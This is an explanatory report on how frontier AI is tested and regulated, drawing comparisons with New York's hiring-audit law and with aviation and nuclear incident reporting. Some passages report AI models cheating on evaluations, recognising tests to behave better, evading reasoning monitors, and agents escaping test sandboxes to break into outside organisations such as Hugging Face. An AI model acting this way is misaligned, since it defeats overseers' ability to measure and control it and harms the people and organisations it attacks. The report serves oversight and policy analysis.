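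These rates suggest that OpenAI's newer models behave worse, yet OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be correct, since a model can behave better overall and worse in one dangerous situation. A regulator comparing models' behaviour before and after a law took effect would therefore have to test the same situations both times.

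### American and European testing

CAISI, the American institute, tests similar abilities. In 2024 its predecessor and AISI jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that its cyber abilities were weaker than those of the leading closed American models. CAISI has also searched its records of agent tests for cases where a model succeeded by finding a leaked solution or exploiting the scoring system.

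The European AI Office has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model when a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access.

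Even with legal access, the Office needs tasks, computers and a secure place to run them. The German trade site etailment reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Security matters even to an experienced tester such as AISI. Nobody was watching its July tests as they ran, so staff noticed the unsanctioned actions only afterwards, through general network monitoring. AISI has since begun adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

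### Why better results may not be due to the law

Developers had reasons to strengthen safeguards before anyone required it. The systems in AISI's 40-fold comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and the first European duties took effect only in August 2025. Developers may have been preparing for those duties, but they may also have wanted to reassure business customers or avoid a scandal. AISI also helps developers find and fix weaknesses, so some of the improvement it measures may come from its own testing.

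AISI found one clue to the causes. In data from a public attack competition, a model's capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. More capable models are not automatically safer, so someone has to decide to spend money on safeguards. Each possible reason for that decision should leave different evidence.

| Reason for the improvement | Likely timing | Where it should be largest |
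|---|---|---|
| Law | As new duties or fines approach | Risks that the law covers |
| Competition | When a rival improves or a big customer makes demands | Products that those customers buy |
| Fear of scandal | After a publicised incident | The kind of misuse in the news |
| Institute testing | After testers report a weakness | The risk they tested |

To tell whether a law led a company to add a safeguard, a regulator would need a dated record of each important safeguard decision, including proposals that managers rejected. Suppose engineers proposed a new filter in January 2026, managers rejected it in February because of its cost, and the same managers approved it in July because the Commission could soon issue fines. That would be good evidence that enforcement changed the decision. If managers had instead approved the filter in January to win a hospital contract, the law would have had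 little to do with the decision, even if the filter met a legal duty.

Developers would know that officials might read the record, so they might write down whichever reason looked best. The regulator could use budgets, customer contracts and emails from the time to help check the record. It could then see whether the time experts needed to attack models successfully rose mainly for the risks that the law covers, and after decisions that developers attributed to the law.

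### How tests wear out

A test stops being useful when every leading model passes it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) defines a task's power to distinguish between models as φ(θ − c) × (1 − z), where θ is the task's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is greatest when θ equals c, because a task that every model or no model can solve does not distinguish between them. The variable z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the task has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it. Even a task of ideal difficulty keeps only a fifth of its power when z is 0.8.

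They argue that replacements get more expensive as models improve, because only a few experts can write tasks that are hard enough. Some of their evidence on the price of expertise comes from micro1, a company with a platform for such experts, but AISI's experience supports the general point. Only six of its narrow cyber tasks take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time and failed the sixth only when AISI limited its tokens. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

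METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software tasks, said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its tasks could therefore fail to reveal a large difference between two models well above that level. A regulator that based a legal threshold on such a test would also have to fix the token limit, because a higher limit can put the same model above the threshold.

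Models can also pass a test by cheating, which means taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibit. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. All five models it tested tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An official who saw only the final scores would overestimate what these models could do without cheating. The same runs might also contain more worrying evidence about how the models behave.

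The opposite error happens when a model recognises a test and hides an ability or behaves better than usual. In a study published in 2025, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no case where a model's written reasoning showed that intention, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. If the transcripts were independent and the monitor missed nothing, zero cases in 2,700 would put the true rate below about one in 900. However, this count would miss a model that concealed its intention.

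Models have since begun to recognize tests more often, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). AISI called this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulation, because signs that the environment was simulated may have affected the models' behavior.

Models that get better at recognising tests can appear to behave better even when their behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 2%. If its successor behaves just as badly in real use but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure 0.5% and may report that bad behaviour has fallen by three-quarters. Volkswagen's software caused the same kind of error by detecting laboratory emissions tests and lowering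 emissions during them.

### Keeping the measurements useful

New, private tasks are the most obvious remedy. Esposito and Zhang propose protected pools of tasks that experts keep replenishing, with public rules for writing and scoring them. But keeping a task private does not make it hard. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a new task, at the first attempt.

When every leading model solves a task, testers can still learn more by measuring how much time and money each model needs. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy task equally often, but GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. That difference could matter as much as a higher success rate to a criminal with a limited budget.

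Making tests more like real use gives models fewer clues that they are being tested and makes the results more relevant. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the institute moved from adapting public hacking puzzles to building networks with several operating systems and defensive tools. AISI also drew on earlier incidents when it studied unsanctioned behaviour. But too much realism can be dangerous, as in the July tests, when open internet access let agents act against real people. A detailed simulation avoids that danger, but AISI acknowledges that tests based on past incidents can miss new kinds of failure.

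Monitoring after release tracks agents doing real work instead of simulated tasks. A developer could count how often agents exceed their instructions per 1,000 hours of use, and a regulator could check a random sample of the records. If agents broke their instructions in 2% of real tasks but in 0.5% of similar tests, officials would have reason to suspect that the models were recognising the tests. This depends on the monitors continuing to work. OpenAI reported that its Astra models could evade the systems that check their written reasoning when researchers instructed them to, so the regulator would need to have its own experts attack the monitors.

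## Reviews of whether companies comply

To tell whether a developer has obeyed the law, officials have to compare what the law requires with what the developer has published and done, because tests can show only how a model behaves. Frontier AI laws are too new to provide much evidence of how well officials do this. New York City's law on hiring software is older, and three groups have separately checked how employers and the city applied it.

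### A law on hiring software

Local Law 144, which New York City began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias by race and sex once a year, publish a summary of the results, and tell applicants that they use the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

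Auditors calculate an "impact ratio" for each group of applicants. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so under this law an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

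In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students spend up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites in autumn 2023, as if looking for a job. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had published a report. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

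Although only 5% of the employers published reports, the rest may not have broken the law. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge this for themselves, so two companies could use the same software and only one of them need an audit. The compliance rate would be 5% if the law covered all 267 employers, but 100% if it covered only the 14 with reports. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

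The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs to comply with the law. Counting published reports would not have revealed this change.

Employers also had a reason not to disclose bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, while a report showing bias could help applicants win much more in a lawsuit. According to Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers might advise a company that breaking the law was safer.

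### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent more than a year looking for every audit published under the law. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. An employer that keeps using a tool needs a new audit every year, but they could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

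Even an audit that followed the rules could reveal little. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the law permits when there are too few real records. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores were no evidence of how the tool treats anyone. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

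Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have had. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and another x applicants had no recorded group, the group's true rate could be anywhere from s/(n + x) to (s + x)/(n + x).

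Suppose a tool selected 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the impact ratio for women was 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not give their sex. If all 40 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.64 if the tool had rejected them all and rise to 1.21 if it had selected them all. Where auditors disclosed the number of applicants with missing data, under the worst assumption 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

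The two studies also give very different impressions of how much bias the audits found. Wright and colleagues counted nine impact ratios below 0.8 out of 386, or 2.3%. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Their sample was larger and later, but most of the gap could arise because the first team counted ratios and the second counted audits. The 13 different reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of those reports would contain at least one, which is close to the 53% in the later study.

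An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison. Anyone with basic statistical training could have spotted these audits in minutes and asked the auditor to explain.

### One violation or seventeen

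The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

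Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits. Gerchick and colleagues had found identical results in several DCI audits for different employers, possibly because of pooled data. The department took all 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the institutions behind the two academic studies.

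The department missed so much partly because it lacked expertise. In June 2025 its head told the city council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But it could have sought expert help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which it had consulted when it wrote the rules. When it reviewed companies, it didn't ask the office about possible violations or follow its own formal procedure, the "Enforcement Workbook". Hiring specialists might have helped, but consulting those the city already had would have cost much less.

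The department also relied mainly on complaints to learn of violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Job applicants also may not know that a tool has scored them or whether the law covers it. Mayuga testified that the department had not received a significant number of complaints and would maintain a "culture of compliance". Because most test calls never reached the department, the low number of complaints was very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law.

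The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and agreed to consult the technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations on the Comptroller's list, so nobody knows how many of the 17 were real. Even if only four were real, including the one the department found, it would have missed three of them.

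### Telling good compliance from weak detection

The number of violations an agency reports depends on how many companies break the rule and what share of them the agency catches. A low number can therefore mean that most companies comply or that reviewers miss many violations. For example, two regulators could each review 100 companies and report three violations, even if one caught every violation and the other missed most of them.

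| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that break the rule | 3 | 50 |
| Share of them that reviewers catch | 100% | 6% |
| Violations reported | 3 | 3 |
| Violators among the 97 companies that passed | 0 | 47 |
| Violators expected in a re-check of 20 companies that passed | 0 | About 10 |

*Invented numbers.*

Published figures would make the two regulators look equally successful. An independent expert could tell them apart by re-checking 20 companies chosen at random from the 97 that passed. Under Regulator B, the chance of finding no violator among the 20 is less than one in a million. A re-check could more easily miss a smaller failure. If 12 of the 97 were violators, a re-check of 20 would miss them all about one time in 20.

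The second reviewers need to know more than the first, or they will make the same mistakes. They should also work without seeing the first verdicts, and someone has to settle the cases where the two reviews disagree. The Comptroller's review did most of this but left the disputed cases unsettled, because the department would not investigate them.

Re-checking companies that passed a review provides no information about companies that nobody reviewed. New York's 32 companies had all published an audit, so they included no employers that had ignored the law altogether. To estimate how many employers ignored it, the city would have to draw a random sample of all employers and ask each one which tools it uses and how. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws create a central public collection of audits, which would be cheaper and would at least show who has filed. They had noticed employers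 and auditors replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address.

Regulators of frontier AI oversee fewer companies, but they too depend partly on companies to say whether they are covered. The European Commission says a developer must notify it when the developer knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models. If a developer wrongly decides that its model does not qualify, the AI Office may have no documents to review, just as New York had none from employers that exempted themselves.

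### How outsiders grade frontier developers

Before any law applied to them, frontier developers made public promises that outsiders could try to check. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily promised the White House that they would, among other things, test models before release and protect model weights from theft. To grade such a promise, a scorer has to turn it into questions with definite answers. For weight security, the scorer might ask whether the company limits which employees can copy the weights and whether outsiders have tested its defenses by trying to break in.

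The scorer then looks for evidence, gives points for each question and combines them into a grade. Outsiders can usually see only what the company has published, so a zero for security may mean that the company has poor security or that it keeps its arrangements secret. This is another case of null compliance, and a fair scorer would report "no evidence" separately from "evidence of failure". It also helps to ask companies to correct mistakes, which is how Wright and colleagues learned of two audit reports that their students had missed.

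Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 or the European code of practice are easier to grade, because companies have to cover a common list of subjects. But two scorers can still judge the same text differently. Suppose two people check whether a framework properly covers each of SB 53's ten headings. Each marks eight headings as covered, and they give the same answer on eight. That is 80% agreement, but two people who each said yes at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of headings on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

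Scorers can agree more often by asking simpler questions, but they learn less from the answers. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a framework mentions outside assessors, but they will disagree more often about whether the planned assessment would catch a dangerous model, which is what the public needs to know. A scoring system with very high agreement may have left out everything that requires judgement. Even when a legal duty includes a numerical formula, reviewers can disagree widely if one looks harder than the other. One of New York's two reviews found one violation, and the other found at least 17 at the same companies.

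The final grade also depends on the weights chosen for each score. Suppose developer A scores 9 out of 10 for disclosure and 4 for safeguards, while developer B scores 5 and 7. With equal weights, A leads 6.5 to 6.0. If safeguards count double, B leads 6.3 to 5.7. Readers should therefore look at the separate scores, because a company can rise in the ranking by publishing more while its safeguards stay the same.

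### How outsiders grade laws

Researchers also score the laws themselves, as Casper and colleagues did when they checked the European Union and the United States against 15 process goals. Local Law 144 might score well by this method because it includes independent yearly audits, publication, notices to applicants and daily fines. A careful scorer would also notice weaknesses visible in the rules, such as that they set no minimum impact ratio and that employers can decide for themselves whether they are covered.

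Scoring legal texts shows what a government has the authority to do. The scores help in comparing countries and finding missing powers, such as the right to inspect a developer, which California lacks. They cannot show whether officials use the powers they have, or whether companies act differently as a result. Reading the text could not have revealed, for example, that the hotline misdirected complaints or that officials did not use their workbook.

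Even a regulator's powers can be hard to determine from the text of a law. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. Scorers who held these different views would give the law different marks for enforcement.

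New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring and promotion tools affect employees. Such a study could reveal effects that scoring the law or counting audit reports cannot.

### The AI Office's first information requests

The European AI Office can demand answers from companies, which most outside scorers cannot do. It first used this power in August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The best available date is 24 August, given by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that cannot be right because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*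 (2026) both reported the requests on 26 August. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September but does not seem to have given their date.

The Commission sent one set of questions about safety and another about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered four subjects:

- how developers stop people, or AI systems, from stealing a model;
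- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- how they take account of safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

At first the Commission named no recipients. Its spokesman said that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety or copyright, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Virkkunen later said that about 10 companies had received requests about safety and about 20 about copyright, and confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). Euractiv had reported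 more than 30 for copyright alone, but Virkkunen's figures fit the spokesman's combined total better.

Legally, each was a "simple request for information", which is the mildest of the Office's formal tools and not an accusation. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline in each request, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that the spokesman stressed that dialogue with all the companies was continuing.

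The Commission does not appear to have published any of the answers, or any finding based on them. So far the public has little more than the number of requests, which is an output measure. The answers will also be hard to generalise from, because the Office did not choose the recipients at random. In August Virkkunen said that some providers had not received the safety questions because the Office had already been in close contact with them. Those providers might have better safeguards than the rest, or they might be more willing to talk.

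The AI Office accepts complaints, as New York's department does, but some of its complainants are much better informed than a job applicant. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, companies that build products on a developer's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules. These companies use the model every day and can see whether it matches the technical documents they receive. They may still hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on, so a low number of complaints would be weak evidence of compliance, as it is in New York.

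### When documents change and conduct does not

A company can answer all of the Office's questions well on paper and go on behaving as before. Researchers call it symbolic compliance when a company responds to a law by changing its documents, job titles or procedures but not its conduct. This can happen without anyone lying, because managers may sincerely believe that a new policy has solved the problem while nobody checks whether engineers follow it.

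Local Law 144 seems to have produced some audit documents that looked like evidence of fairness but provided little. One software vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, though the public version appeared to leave out the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. These documents don't prove that the employers' conduct stayed the same, because nobody outside could observe it.

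To expose symbolic compliance, a regulator needs evidence other than what the company wrote for it. The AI Office's four safety subjects show what such evidence could be.

| Subject | What a company can write | What would show its conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of models | A security policy | Results of break-in attempts by outside experts |
| Access for evaluators | A promise of access | The evaluators' own account of what they could test, and for how long |
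| Outside recommendations | A procedure for considering them | Which ones it adopted, when, and why it refused the rest |
| Monitoring after release | A description of the system | The share of planted misuse attempts that it caught |

An official who does not understand the subject can misread even these measures. Suppose a developer adopted 10 of the evaluators' 12 recommendations. Those 10 might only change documentation, leaving serious weaknesses covered by the other two unaddressed. Someone with experience of safety testing would first ask the evaluators to rank their recommendations by importance. The Commission also sent developers guidance on how outside evaluation should work, according to TVN24. Developers may now describe their evaluations in the words of that guidance, so similar answers will be weak evidence of similar practice.

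The AI Office may be better placed than outsiders to tell whether a developer's conduct has changed, because it has received information from developers and held technical meetings with them about their safety practices since August 2025. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office expects to hold more of these meetings and to use formal powers when they are not enough. If officials kept dated notes of each developer's practices at the time, they could check the answers developers give from August 2026 against those notes, subject by subject.

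## Incident reports, near misses and whistleblowers

An information request covers only what officials thought to ask about. Reports from companies and their employees can alert officials to failures that nobody expected, including near misses. Aviation and nuclear power have collected such reports since the 1970s. The reporting duties for frontier AI were less than a year old when AI agents broke into several outside organisations in 2026, and the public learned of those break-ins from sources other than the required reports.

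### Why pilots report to NASA

In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but the company had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

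In April 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to fill that gap. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews among those who report. They can describe something that went wrong or a hazard that hasn't hurt anyone yet.

The FAA pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA runs it. Pilots have good reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, because it can suspend their licences. The FAA began collecting reports itself in 1975 but soon handed the work to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes their names before passing anything on.

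People who report to NASA get two kinds of protection. A federal regulation quoted by NASA (2016) bars the FAA from using the reports, or anything derived from them, in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reported to NASA within 10 days, did not break the rule deliberately and has committed no other violation in the past five years. Pilots who fear being caught therefore have a reason to report quickly.

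Suppose a pilot reports that two nearby navigation points have similar names and that her crew entered the wrong one. An analyst with flying or air traffic experience judges how urgent the report is. If the confusion could soon cause a crash, NASA alerts the FAA, which can rename one of the points. The analyst may phone the pilot for missing details, then removes her name, codes the report and adds it to a public database. Less urgent reports may end up in a newsletter or a research study, as NASA's *program briefing* describes.

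NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, and the FAA decides whether to change a chart, a procedure or a rule. After the crash of Flight 514, the FAA required pilots cleared for an approach to hold their last assigned altitude until they reach a charted part of the route. If NASA's reporting system had existed before the crash, the United crew's report could at least have prompted a warning.

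By 2012 NASA had received more than a million reports and issued about 5,550 alerts, or about one for every 180 reports. Most of the work is finding the few reports that need urgent action. The total number of reports is a poor guide to how safe flying is, because people choose whether to report. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against drawing statistical conclusions from it. It also notes that many airlines now analyse flight data automatically and encourage pilots to explain anything unusual to the airline, which could change what pilots send to NASA.

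### How close a reactor came to an accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, relies less on voluntary reports. Operators must send it figures every quarter, and it gives each figure a colour. For example, up to three unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation (roughly a year's running) is green, more than three is white, more than six is yellow and more than 25 is red. The NRC also colours its inspectors' findings by how much each problem raises the risk of an accident, and it inspects a plant more as its results get worse.

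These grades rarely differ between plants. In 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the highest performance category and the other five were in the second-highest, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

Since 1979 the NRC has also estimated how close individual events came to damaging a reactor's core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. For an event such as a power cut at the plant, analysts estimate the probability that core damage would follow, given what had already failed. For broken equipment, they estimate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They call the fault a "precursor" if the increase was one in a million or more.

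One precursor from 2024 was an oil leak, caused by a failed gasket, in an emergency diesel generator at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State. These generators power the cooling equipment if the plant loses its connection to the grid. The NRC counted the fault as lasting 195 days and gave it a white finding. The analysts had to work out what might have happened if the plant had needed the generator during that time.

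The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the steps between the fault and an accident. Apart from the 195 days, the numbers here are invented:

- The plant loses its grid connection once in 40 years on average, so the chance of losing it within 195 days is about 1.3%.
- The missing generator adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance that the remaining backup equipment cannot cool the core.
- Staff fail to restore power in time in one case out of five.

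The product is about 2.7 in a million. The NRC's real analyses use a computer model of each plant to add up many such sequences. Its white finding means the real figure for FitzPatrick was between 1 and 10 in a million.

These probabilities let the NRC compare a leaking generator with a fire or a stuck valve, even when none of them hurt anyone. Calculating them requires knowing how a reactor can fail and how often each part fails. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI agent's escape could turn into a catastrophe. An AI regulator could still record which safeguards failed in each incident and which one stopped it, which would at least distinguish harmless errors from near misses.

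### Davis-Besse and the missing indicator

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracks and eaten away about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure.

The plant's performance indicators had been green because none measured corrosion of the lid. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that the NRC and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected somebody to notice a leak before it did serious damage. The NRC's precursor analysts later estimated that the plant's problems over the previous year had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000. That is at least 600 times the increase at FitzPatrick.

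The NRC had also missed a late chance to find the cavity. In 2001 its staff were ready to order the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until February 2002, partly because of a risk estimate. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concluded in 2004 that the estimate was flawed and had understated the danger. An NRC task force concluded that the corrosion could have been prevented. It found that the regulator, the owner and the industry had failed to follow up on experience at other plants, and that the NRC had not put together information it already had.

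The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The NRC began requiring regular direct inspections of vessel lids. GAO also told the NRC to develop a way of assessing safety culture, meaning whether managers and staff put safety first, and the NRC added this to its oversight of all plants in 2006. The NRC was not satisfied until 2009 that Davis-Besse's owner had fixed its organisational problems there.

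An AI regulator could repeat the NRC's 1993 mistake if it assumed that developers would notice an escaping agent before it did any damage. It would then see no need to measure how long they take to notice.

### The channels for AI incidents

Under California's *SB 53*, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

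From January 2027, the Office will send anonymised yearly summaries of the reports to the legislature and the governor. California's public-records law does not cover the reports, so outsiders may see only the summaries. NASA can easily keep one pilot among thousands anonymous, but an informed reader might identify one of a handful of AI developers from a single technical detail. The Office may therefore have to leave out the most useful details.

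Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

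The European duty is broader. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that the company never puts on the market.

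Employees can report suspected breaches directly to the AI Office. In November 2025 the Office opened an encrypted online tool that lets them report anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation only since 2 August 2026, so anonymity was their main protection for the tool's first eight months. Business customers can also complain to the Office about a model, and anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system.

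SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. It protects only employees whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an accountant who noticed that managers had cancelled a safety test would have to rely on other laws. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

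These tools suit employees who want to accuse an employer, whereas aviation's system also works for people who want to admit their own mistakes. An engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet has no equivalent of NASA to report it to, and neither California nor the EU promises to waive a penalty for a company that reports promptly.

### Three breaches in 2026

The break-ins by AI agents were the first serious test of these channels.

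| | Hugging Face | Outside organisations (Anthropic) | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | From April | 18 June |
| Developer's discovery | 20 July | Apparently late July | Mid-August |
| Notice to government | Date not public | Date unclear | 10 September |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 24 September, by the prime minister |
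| Legal duty or voluntary | Voluntary | Apparently voluntary | Voluntary |

OpenAI had several warnings before the first breach. According to its technical report, the agents were not supposed to have free internet access, but on 26 May some of them got out through a shared software store, and an internal team saw signs of this at the time. A monitoring alert followed on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and within a day agents had found another way out.

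Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found the link to its own agents only on 20 July, after another alert, and published its first account a day later (OpenAI, 2026). A spokesperson said the company had told law enforcement and other authorities but gave no date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

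California law does not seem to have required a report of the hack. An official of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, the news site Mission Local reported. In July, Arnold and Llerena had expected doubt about whether the incident had to be reported. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test had not been designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But they found it hard to argue that the incident demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Federal law does not require reports on internal models or incidents, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*.

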